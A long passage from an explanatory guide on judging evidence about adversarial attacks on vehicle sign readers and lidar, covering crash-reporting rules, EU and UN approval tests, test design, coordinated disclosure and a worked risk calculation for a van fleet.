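Companies can fairly reply that attackers in papers often know more than real ones would. Athalye's and Tramèr's groups had the full design of every defense, and making the object that fooled camera and lidar together also required such knowledge. A vandal doesn't have it, and a car's software may change before anyone can work out how it operates. A successful adaptive attack in a laboratory shows that a defense can fail, but it doesn't show that anyone will defeat that defense on a road.

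The reply is weaker for the lidar attack. The attacker needs only a rough idea of where the sensor is scanning and gets it from the sensor's own light. The main obstacles are practical. The published version works on a straight, flat road, and the attacker must know the lidar's height. It cost about $2,300 in parts, plus about $11,400 for laboratory instruments and a laptop, which rules out most pranksters but not a determined group. Anyone can buy an XT32 and practice on it, whereas a robotaxi company's private sensor is harder to get. For the thermal cameras, the settings an attacker needs are in online manuals and data sheets.

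It helps to ask what kind of attacker a company assumed when it tested its fix. Someone who copies a published attack is the easiest to stop. Someone who buys the product, reads its manual and experiments for a few months is a realistic threat to anything on general sale, and a regulator could reasonably require defenses to stop at least that attacker. An attacker with the full design is less likely, but a defense that stops even that attacker doesn't depend on keeping the design secret. The company can run this last test without revealing anything to outsiders, because its own engineers already have the design.

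## Look for evidence that neither side controls

Researchers choose which attacks to publish, and companies choose which of their own tests to mention. Neither side can select as easily from crash records and official approvals. These sources are worth checking, but regulators designed them for other purposes, and they contain less information about attacks than people tend to assume.

### When "no customer has met this problem" is evidence

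A company's statement that no customer has ever reported the attack, even if true, is evidence only about whether the attack has caused harm. If nobody has yet put tape on a sign in front of a particular car, the lack of reports doesn't show how the car would react.

A lack of reported attacks is also weak evidence about harm unless people would have heard of an attack. Someone has to notice that the car made a mistake, connect the mistake to the sign, and report it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers notice the mistake in half of all attacks, somebody inspects the sign in a fifth of those cases, and a tenth of the inspections lead to a public report. Only 1% of attacks would then become known.

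The table shows how many attacks an empty record can rule out, using the same 95% calculation as for test runs.

| Share of attacks that become public | An empty record rules out this many attacks or more |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Drivers probably recognize only a small share of attacks on driver-assistance systems. If a sticker hides a stop sign from the car and the driver stops anyway, the driver has little reason to notice the attack. If the car brakes for an image projected for half a second, the driver would probably blame an ordinary false alarm.

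A driverless taxi fleet is different because its operator can keep sensor recordings and review every odd stop. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a driver. If Waymo said it had searched its recordings for altered signs and found none, that would be good evidence that such attacks are rare in the areas it serves, and much better evidence than a statement that it knew of none.

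### What the US crash reports can show

In the United States, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, which can drive without constant supervision, or Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a driver supervises. Companies must report crashes they learn about from any source, including news stories and lawsuits, even if they haven't verified the facts. Those that don't comply can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

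But an attack appears in this data only if it meets several conditions:

- It must contribute to a physical impact that causes damage or injury, or allegedly does. A near miss doesn't count.
- The system must have been on at some point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, or the driver must have tried to turn it on.
- With Level 2 systems, the crash must also kill someone, send someone to the hospital, involve a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user, or set off an air bag. With automated driving, a tow-away or minor property damage can be enough.

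McAfee's tape attack could cause a serious crash that the order doesn't cover. Cruise control alone manages only speed, so it is a Level 1 system. If a driver with Autosteer off accepted the false limit of 85 mph and hit another car, Tesla would not have to report the crash under the order. The order also doesn't cover sign readers that only display a number.

Even when a crash qualifies, the report may not mention the sign. The order names nine fields that companies must update if they learn something new about a serious crash, including the damage and the car's movement beforehand, but only the narrative has obvious room for an altered sign. Whoever writes it would have to know about the alteration, and the first report is due within five days. A projected image will be gone by then, though somebody who goes back to look may still find a sticker.

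Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep the narrative and the software version confidential. NHTSA still sees both, so a regulator can learn more from these reports than a journalist can. According to NHTSA's data page, companies sometimes classified driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse, under earlier versions of the order.

Finding no attacks on driver assistance in the public data is therefore very weak evidence that there have been none. The data is more informative about driverless cars, but only for attacks that end in a crash.

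### What real attackers do

Attackers in other fields seem to prefer simple methods. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. (Attackers use gradients to work out how to change each pixel.) The database does contain a report on altered street signs, but it is a news article about laboratory research, IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017), so a match in the database doesn't prove that an attack happened on the road.

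The group also studied a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 web pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data, and in a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that attackers have used for decades. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector in the fewest attempts, the teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

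This evidence is incomplete because the researchers looked at pages where the detector's result was uncertain. A well-optimized attack might fool the detector completely, and such a page would not have been among them. On whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues write, "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a later paper on detecting network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of such attacks, but it cites the same group, so it is not independent evidence.

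A carmaker can fairly cite this work to argue that few vandals will optimize a patch against its recognition model, but not to dismiss McAfee's tape, because an attacker who prefers simple methods would probably start with something similar.

A recent series of attacks on public roads was even simpler. Police believe that one man has egged Waymo's cars at least 30 times since the company launched its Denver service in September 2026. Tangermann (2026) explains in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* that the man stops in front of a car and places traffic cones around it, which the software treats as a no-go zone. The incidents cost Waymo roughly $2,000 in total. The district attorney's office did not press charges because it saw no damage. The man's motive is unknown, but Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026) notes that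 his car is registered to a company that leases vehicles to a rival ride service.

The cars recognize the cones correctly, so the cones are not adversarial examples. But the case shows that people will exploit a driverless car's rules, and that a fleet operator notices when they do. These incidents probably don't count as crashes under NHTSA's order, so someone who searched only the crash data could miss all of them.

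As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of anyone maliciously altering a sign or lane line to fool a car on a public road. Such attacks are probably rare, but the records are too patchy to show that none has happened.

### What Mobileye's six laboratories tested

Companies also cite official approval. Mobileye announced in July 2023 that six independent laboratories in five European countries had confirmed that its speed-limit reader meets or exceeds EU requirements. The European Commission published the test procedure in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021).

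| Part of the test | Procedure | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Signs that show a number | The laboratory places at least three different signs that are not on the car's map, and drives past them | The car displays every limit within 2 seconds of passing the sign |
| Signs that imply a limit, such as a city entrance | The laboratory selects at least three different signs | The car determines the correct limit for each |
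| Road drive | Normally 400 km on city streets, country roads and highways, at least 15% of it in darkness | The limit is correct for at least 90% of the distance, and at least 80% on each type of road |

The regulation requires all test signs to be free of significant damage, such as vandalism, and not even partly covered. McAfee's taped sign would almost certainly not qualify. Because the procedure includes no deceptive signs, six laboratories that follow it provide no more evidence about attacks than one does.

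The regulation allows "temporarily modified" signs in tests on public roads, a phrase that could mislead a reader. They test whether the car reads the sign instead of looking up the limit on a map, and they must still meet the normal standards for design and condition.

The test may even reward cars for relying on signs in a way that attackers can exploit. A car has to recognize temporary signs at roadworks, so it must accept a limit that its map doesn't contain. In the 2019 conference call about phantoms, Mobileye's executives argued that a car could use inputs such as GPS to detect a false sign. But a car that always used its map's limit over the one its camera read could fail this test. A manufacturer can still require more evidence before the car accepts an implausibly large increase in the limit, as long as the car doesn't reject a genuine sign.

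The pass marks are also modest. Three correct readings in three attempts prove little, and a car can display the wrong limit for 40 of the 400 kilometers and still pass. Manufacturers must document how the system handles the other signs in the EU's catalogue and maintain its performance for 14 years after the car is built. These requirements are sensible for a function that advises a driver, but none of them concerns altered signs.

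Mobileye's announcement says the EU requirements include detecting signs in harsh weather. But the regulation's minimum conditions exclude fog, heavy rain and snow that affect visibility, and direct blinding sunlight. The approved software runs on the EyeQ4 and EyeQ6 chips, so the approval is not evidence about the EyeQ3 camera that McAfee fooled.

Passing does show that the system can read clean, standard signs, so the approval is useful as a kind of control. A buyer could turn to Mobileye's own collection of driving video for evidence about altered signs. Mobileye (2023) says the collection contains tens of millions of clips and that the company validated the system on real-world data before the laboratories tested it. If the clips include vandalized signs, Mobileye could publish how often the system misread them.

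### Cybersecurity and safety standards

Cybersecurity approval mainly covers how a company manages risks, so it is less relevant than it sounds. The table describes the regulation and standards that companies cite most often.

| Rule or standard | What it asks of the company | What compliance shows about an altered sign |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Run an approved system for finding, testing and monitoring cyber risks, and report to the approval authority at least once a year | The company has a process that should consider relevant threats; no fixed test with altered signs |
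| ISO/SAE 21434 | Analyze threats and manage their risks throughout a vehicle's life | The company may have rated the attack and accepted the risk |
| ISO 21448 | Reduce hazards that arise when nothing is broken but a function isn't good enough, such as a camera that misreads a dirty sign | Useful evidence about natural damage; the standard excludes cybersecurity threats |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Manage safety risks from AI components, including problems with their training data | The company has a process for AI errors; no fixed test with altered signs |

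Most of the threats listed in Regulation 155 concern networks, software and updates. One entry mentions manipulating the information a sensor collects, but its example is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. A carmaker could reasonably read the entry as including or excluding tape on a road sign.

The taped sign can therefore go unexamined under both standards. Mobileye said it did not consider the tape an adversarial attack. On that view, the misreading is an ordinary weakness of the sign reader, and the company should analyze it under ISO 21448. If the tape is an attack, it belongs in the cybersecurity risk assessment. A regulator can ask for either analysis, including the risk rating and any tests behind it. If neither covers altered signs, the company's compliance with the standards is not evidence against the researchers' findings.

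### The new UN rules on automated driving

The first global rules for driverless vehicles take a similar approach. A UN forum adopted them on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that officials expect them to take effect in January 2027.

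Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe automated-driving rules that rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on a company's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use and its safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, according to a summary of the matching technical regulation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

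Approval under these rules won't by itself show that a car resists stickers or projections. But a regulator can request the part of the safety case that covers deliberate alterations, along with the tests behind it. The cybersecurity requirements may also change. A UN task force's agenda for September 2026 included a review of them (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

A separate UN rule covers systems that steer and control speed under supervision. According to its text on EUR-Lex, these systems support the driver but do not replace one. Approval under that rule therefore does not show whether a real driver would catch the error.

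Better recordings could eventually help settle disputes. Under a May 2026 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), automated cars should save camera images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. At 30 mph, a car covers about 94 meters in seven seconds, so the images would probably show an altered stop sign at the junction where the car crashed, but not a false speed limit it had accepted a kilometer earlier.

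### A test that both sides could accept in advance

None of the road records or approvals described so far can settle whether a particular car misreads a particular altered sign. Someone has to test that, and the losing side will find it much harder to dismiss the result if both sides agreed to the test's design beforehand.

In McAfee's dispute with Mobileye, for example, the test agreement would cover the EyeQ3 car that McAfee fooled and a newer version that supposedly resists the attack. It would specify the camera, chip, software release and any map data for each. An independent operator would rent the cars from ordinary owners or dealers, because a car supplied by the manufacturer might have special software. The operator would also block updates until the test is over.

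Each car would pass four versions of the 35 mph sign:

- the plain sign
- the sign with McAfee's tape on the 3
- the sign with the same amount of tape in another place
- a sign that the researchers have redesigned to fool the newer car

With 60 passes for each combination of car and sign, the test needs 480 passes. At five minutes each, they would take 40 hours, which the operator could spread over ten half-days in different light. The operator would mix the order of the passes and have the cars driven at 35 mph, since crawling past the sign could give a misleading result. On some passes, the driver would engage the cruise control to see whether a false reading changes the set speed.

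If a car never misreads one of the signs in 60 independent passes, its true error rate for that sign is below about 5%. But if results from the same day have a correlation of 0.2 (an invented value), the 60 passes provide only as much information as 30 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 10%. The two sides should agree in advance which figure they will quote.

They would also write down anything else they might argue about later, such as what counts as a misreading and when the operator may repeat a pass. The operator could repeat a pass if, for example, a truck blocked the view, but not because the result was unwelcome. Neither side could end the test early because it liked the score so far.

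The researchers should redesign the sign in a separate stage before the counted passes begin. They would get the newer car for perhaps two weeks, with a fixed budget and a description of any defense. They would then settle on one design, and only new passes with that design would count. If the design failed, the company could claim only that this team had not beaten the car with that much time and money.

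The researchers should also record their hours, expenses and failed attempts, because an attack that takes two people an afternoon is a more realistic threat than one that takes a laboratory two weeks with the company's help. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defenses. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time.

The operator can film the dashboard, but only the car's logs show what the camera software detected and at what distance. In a car with spatial memorization, those logs could show whether the detector resisted the alteration or had read the sign once and remembered it. The company controls the logs, so the operator should copy them every day before either side sees the results. Some cars may need extra logging because, for example, EU privacy rules limit what speed-assistance systems may keep about individual speeding incidents. The operator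 would need to check that the extra logging doesn't change how the car reads signs.

An approval laboratory has the right skills to run the test, but carmakers may be among its regular customers. It would be more independent if a regulator or an insurer hired it. Both sides could watch, and the laboratory would publish the results of every run, including failures.

The two sides can even agree on their conclusions before the first pass:

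| Result | Conclusion that both sides accept |
|---|---|
| The older car often misreads the taped sign; the newer car never does | The newer version resists this attack, and the older one remains vulnerable |
| The newer car reads the taped sign but misreads the redesigned one | The newer version stops the published attack but not an adaptive one |
| The older car also reads the taped sign correctly | The copy of the attack may be faulty, so the original researchers must check it |
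| Tape in another place works as well as tape on the 3 | Ordinary damage can cause the error, without a carefully placed alteration |
| A car often misreads the plain sign | The sign reader is unreliable in these conditions even without an attack |

### Cost, secrecy and disclosure

Such a test would probably cost tens of thousands of dollars, mostly for the track, cars and staff. That is a lot for a university group but little for a carmaker facing a possible recall. The risks of testing an altered speed-limit sign on a closed track are manageable. Tests of attacks on steering or braking might need soft obstacles and a second set of controls. Altering a sign on a public road would endanger other drivers and is generally illegal.

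Secrecy is harder to resolve because the company may not want rivals to study its logs. The operator could publish only whether the car detected the sign at each distance, but it would also have to name the cars and versions, or owners couldn't use the results.

Publication could also help someone copy the attack. Security researchers usually reduce this risk through coordinated disclosure, in which they report the flaw privately, give the company time to investigate and repair it, and publish on an agreed date. For ordinary software, 90 days is a common deadline. Cars may need longer because a carmaker has to test the repair and may depend on a supplier for it.

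McAfee published its results 145 days after informing Tesla and 139 days after informing Mobileye. By then, neither company had expressed plans to fix the existing platform. Delaying publication protects drivers while a company prepares a fix, but once the company has decided not to make one, further delay only keeps owners from learning about the risk.

How much detail to publish depends on the attack. Anyone who reads a description of McAfee's tape can copy it, so there is little to hold back. For an optimized patch, researchers can publish the method and results, keep the printable file private, and share it with regulators and other carmakers. But secrecy makes the work harder to check, as Wang's group found when it had to rebuild three attacks.

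Mobileye's policy bars researchers from disclosing vulnerabilities publicly, whereas coordinated disclosure only delays publication. Researchers should therefore agree on a publication date before they accept a company's terms. If the two sides can't agree, an outside coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center, which handles vulnerability reports across the software industry, can pass on the findings and help set a date.

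## Combine the evidence and decide: a worked example

The evidence is usually still uneven after these checks, but somebody has to decide. A rough calculation can show which unknowns the decision depends on. The case below is invented, as are any numbers without a named source.

A parcel company runs 500 vans of one model. Their cruise control adopts any speed limit the camera reads, without asking the driver. The company's safety manager reads about a new sticker that makes recognition software read a 30 mph sign as 80. It works 60% of the time on research models. The supplier says the current software version is not affected, and the manager has confirmed that the vans run it. The manager can leave the function on, switch it off, or pay for tests first.

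### How likely is it that the vans can be fooled?

Bayes' rule describes how far new evidence should change a belief. You estimate how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true, divide that by how likely it would be if the belief were false, and multiply the old odds by the result to get the new odds. If the evidence is three times as likely when the belief is true, odds of 1 to 2 (a probability of one in three) become 3 to 2 (three in five).

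The calculation needs a starting probability, called a prior. Wang and colleagues fooled one of the four car models they tested. If the manager first assumes that every share of vulnerable models, from none to all, is equally likely, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (1 + 1)/(4 + 2), or one in three, that the next model is vulnerable.

The 60% shouldn't raise that figure. All the attacks in Wang's test had already worked on research models, so the prior already allows for a result like this.

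If the supplier would issue a denial whether or not the sticker fools its camera, the denial has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability that the camera is vulnerable stays at one in three. A clean, dated test log for a named version would lower that probability. Suppose a supplier would send such a log 60% of the time if its camera resists the sticker and 10% of the time if it doesn't. The log is then six times as likely to come from a supplier whose camera resists the sticker, so the odds that the camera is vulnerable fall from 1:2 to 1:12, a probability of about 8%.

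Suppose the manager gets ten track runs with one of the company's own vans and a faithful copy of the sticker, and the van reads 30 every time. The strength of this evidence depends on how often a working sticker would succeed.

| If the van can be fooled, the sticker works on | Chance of ten failures in a row anyway | Probability that the van can be fooled, after the test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of passes | 0.1% | 0.05% |
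| 25% of passes | 5.6% | 2.7% |
| 10% of passes | 35% | 15% |

Ten runs all but rule out a reliable attack, but they only halve the probability of an unreliable one.

The table also assumes that the runs are independent, which is doubtful if they all take place on one afternoon. Wang's group ran each combination three times, got the same result each time, and thought a few more attempts would probably not change the results. Suppose a working sticker succeeds every time on half of all afternoons and never on the others. Ten failures in one afternoon then count as a single failure, and the probability falls only to 20%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, treat this dependence as a second unknown, alongside the failure rate.

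### From a misread sign to a crash

The van can be fooled, but that doesn't mean anyone will try or that harm will follow. RAND, a US research institute, separates these questions for terrorism. It defines threat as the probability of an attack in a given period, vulnerability as the probability of damage if an attack happens, and consequences as the size of the damage. Combining them gives the expected loss per year.

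The manager can use a published average for the cost of a crash. In *Costs of Motor Vehicle Crashes to Employers*, Miller and McKnight (2026) estimate that a crash on the job costs a US employer an average of $55,772.

| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The van can be fooled | 1 in 3 | Prior, before any track runs |
| Within a year, someone puts the sticker on a sign along the company's routes | 10% | Assumed |
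| Passes with the function on before the sticker is gone | 400 | Assumed |
| Passes on which the van reads 80 | 50% | Assumed, if the van can be fooled |
| Misreadings the driver doesn't correct in time | 5% | Assumed |
| Uncorrected misreadings that end in a crash | 1 in 20 | Assumed |
| Cost of a crash to the company | $55,772 | Miller and McKnight |

If the vans can be fooled, one altered sign leads to 200 misreadings, 10 of which go uncorrected, and half a crash on average, which costs about $27,900. With a 10% chance of such a sign each year, the expected loss is about $2,790 a year. Since there is only a one-in-three chance that the vans can be fooled, the expected loss falls to about $930 a year.

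The crash cost could be too low, because a van that speeds up in a 30 mph zone may crash harder than usual. Automotive Fleet gives the report's averages as $11,794 for a crash with only property damage and $927,276 for each death.

The 10% is much less certain. Khalilikhah and Heaslip (2017), in *Prediction of Traffic Sign Vandalism that Obstructs Critical Messages to Drivers*, found vandalism on about 1,500 (1.5%) of more than 97,000 signs on Utah's state roads, including 106 signs that regulated speed. But the survey counted paint, dents, bullet holes and ordinary stickers, and it recorded the damage present at one time, not how much appeared in a year.

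Some vandals do change the number on a speed limit sign. KTVU's *Some Oakland residents concerned after vandalism to speed limit sign* describes a single strip of black tape that turned a 15 mph limit near an elementary school into 115. Most people would take that for a prank, and nothing suggests it was aimed at cars' cameras, but a camera might still read the limit as 115.

None of this gives an annual probability of a designed sticker appearing on the company's routes. RAND advises against relying on one best guess when the inputs are this uncertain, so the manager should try several. If the probability is 0.1%, the expected loss is about $9 a year. If someone is already putting up these stickers in the city, so that the company can expect one on its routes this year, the expected loss is about $9,300. Proof that the vans can be fooled would only triple the estimate, so the manager would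 learn more from asking the city's sign crews what they have found than from reading another paper about research models.

### The cheap precaution and the price of a test

The company can switch off automatic speed setting and leave the speed-limit display on. If this costs $400 a year in staff time and inconvenience, the manager should do it, because the expected loss from leaving the function on is $930. The two amounts would be equal at a threat of about 4% a year. No attack of this kind has been confirmed on a public road, so a manager could reasonably put the threat below 4% and leave the function on. The sums are small enough that neither choice would be a serious mistake.

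The same precaution might cost another company far more. If automatic speed setting keeps its drivers within the limit, switching it off could lead to fines and crashes. Even one extra crash every nine years would cost about $6,000 a year.

A test is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. A perfect test would always show whether the vans can be fooled. If the manager would otherwise switch the function off, that test would save the cost of the precaution in the two cases out of three in which the vans are safe, so it is worth at most two-thirds of that cost.

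| Threat | Yearly cost of switching off | Expected loss if left on | Best choice without a test | Most that a perfect test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | $400 | $930 | Switch off | $267 |
| 10% a year | $6,000 | $930 | Leave on | Nothing |
| Stickers already in the city | $400 | $9,300 | Switch off | $267 |
| Stickers already in the city | $6,000 | $9,300 | Switch off | $4,000 |

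In the second row, the test is worth nothing because the company should leave the function on even if the vans can be fooled. The expected loss would then be $2,790, still less than $6,000.

Driving past the sign accounts for little of a test's cost. Wang's group needed a little over two hours per car for 14 signs with three runs each. Suppose ten runs cost $3,000, including the track, the staff and the printed stickers. At that price, they are worth buying only in the last row, where they save nearly the full $4,000 because a sticker that works on half of all passes would almost certainly succeed at least once.

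If the sticker works on only 10% of passes, ten test runs will often miss the effect, but the sticker will also do only a fifth as much damage. Even with stickers in the city and vans known to be vulnerable, the expected loss would be about $5,600. A company whose precaution costs $6,000 would therefore leave the function on whatever the test showed, so it doesn't need the test.

### Where the calculation is weak

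A prior based on four cars can easily be wrong, and other readings of the evidence are just as defensible. Because the new sticker targets speed limit signs, one could count only the three cars that read those signs in Wang's test, none of which was fooled. Or one could add the car in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), whose sign reader the researchers fooled consistently in real driving. But teams that fail to fool a car are less likely to publish, so adding published successes one by one makes the prior too high.

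Designers of safety-critical software face the same difficulty. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that a complete prior often contains assumptions nobody can justify. In its method, the assessor states only what they can defend, then uses the most cautious prior that fits those statements. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) also applies this method to autonomous vehicles. If the manager could defend only the statement that the vans are at most 50% likely to be vulnerable, the cautious prior would be 50%.

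| Starting point | Prior | After ten failures, if a working sticker succeeds on 50% of passes | After ten failures, if it succeeds on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three cars that read speed limits | 20% | 0.02% | 8% |
| One of four cars | 33% | 0.05% | 15% |
| One of four, plus the car fooled in 2019 | 43% | 0.07% | 21% |
| "No more likely than not" | 50% | 0.1% | 26% |

After ten runs, the choice of prior hardly matters if a working sticker is reliable, but it still makes a threefold difference if the sticker is unreliable.

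A more serious weakness is that the calculation treats "this sticker fools the van" and "some sticker fools the van" as the same claim. In Wang's test, four of the six stop-sign patterns failed against the one vulnerable car. Suppose that only a third of patterns work on a vulnerable van, and that those that work do so reliably. Ten failures with one pattern then lower the probability that some pattern fools the van only from 33% to 25%, and ninety more runs with the same sticker would leave it at 25%. Ten failures with each of six patterns would lower it to about 4%, if each pattern's success is independent of the others'. A company worried about attackers who can redesign a sticker should therefore spend its money on testing more patterns.

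Attackers also affect the other steps. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepts dividing risk into threat, vulnerability and consequences, but concludes that simply multiplying them is not adequate for terrorism. Unlike a flood, an intelligent attacker looks for weak points and moves on when defenders strengthen them.

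Suppose the 10% threat in the van example is an average, and attackers go ahead only if the sticker first works on a rented van. The threat is then 30% if the vans are vulnerable and zero if they aren't. The expected loss is about $2,790, three times the earlier figure. To avoid underestimating the loss, the manager should estimate how likely an attack is *if the vans can be fooled*, and revise the estimate whenever someone posts a convincing video.

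### The same evidence for a regulator

A regulator has to consider every vehicle of the model and everyone a crash might hurt. Employers pay only 17% of the economic cost of US highway crashes, according to Miller and McKnight. FMCSA's *Crash Cost Methodology* (2026), from the federal agency that oversees trucks and buses, includes the value of lives and health. It puts the average cost to society at about $49,000 for a crash without injuries, $331,000 for one with injuries and $15.2 million for a fatal one. These figures are for large vehicles, so they are only a rough guide for vans.

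Suppose that 30% of crashes injure someone and another 1% kill someone. The average crash then costs society about $285,000, five times the employer's figure, and deaths account for more than half of that. Suppose also that 20 altered signs appear across the country each year, each with the same effect as in the company's case. Before any test, the regulator would expect about 3.3 crashes a year, costing about $950,000 in total.

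After ten failed runs with a sticker that might still work on 10% of passes, the expected loss is about $85,000 a year. The parcel company could ignore its small share, but if the vans stay on the road for ten years, the expected loss totals about $850,000, so the regulator has good reason to pay tens of thousands of dollars for a decisive test.

US law doesn't require the regulator to wait for a crash. In a bulletin on automated safety technology, NHTSA (2016) explains that it considers the harm a defect is likely to cause. If the hazard is serious enough, even an "exceedingly small" number of expected injuries can make the risk unreasonable, and the rarity of failures may matter less. If the agency knows the cause of a software hazard, it can conclude that a defect exists before any failure has happened. The bulletin is guidance and doesn't have the force of law.

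A draft in the Federal Register (2016) also set out how NHTSA would judge how likely a malicious attack is when nobody has recorded one yet. It would consider how long the weakness has been known, how much expertise and equipment an attacker needs, how easy it is to learn how the system works, and how long the opportunity lasts. On those factors, a sticker that anyone can print and put up at night looks more worrying than a lidar attack that takes laboratory instruments.

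NHTSA left cybersecurity out of the final bulletin, so this list is a useful set of questions rather than settled policy. The final version also omits the draft's statement that a failure must be attributable to the vehicle and not to road conditions. A supplier might have used that statement to argue that a vandalized sign is a road condition.

### The same evidence for a journalist

With a one-in-three probability, a journalist can't state as fact either "a sticker can make these vans speed" or "these vans are safe". The journalist can report that the sticker worked on research models, that the supplier denies the vans are affected, and that nobody has published a test of the vans. After the track runs, "the sticker failed in all ten runs" is accurate regardless of the prior, if the journalist names the version and describes the conditions.

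The expected loss matters less to a journalist, except that publishing a printable copy of the sticker could make an attack more likely. Each ten-percentage-point increase in threat adds about $930 a year to the expected loss of a company like this one.

A journalist can also check the supplier's denial by asking for the test log. Under the earlier assumptions, a supplier with a sound camera would fail to send a clean log 40% of the time, perhaps because its lawyers object, and a supplier with a vulnerable camera would fail to send one 90% of the time. A refusal would therefore raise the probability that the vans can be fooled from 33% to 53%, which is a reason to keep asking but not enough to report that they can be.
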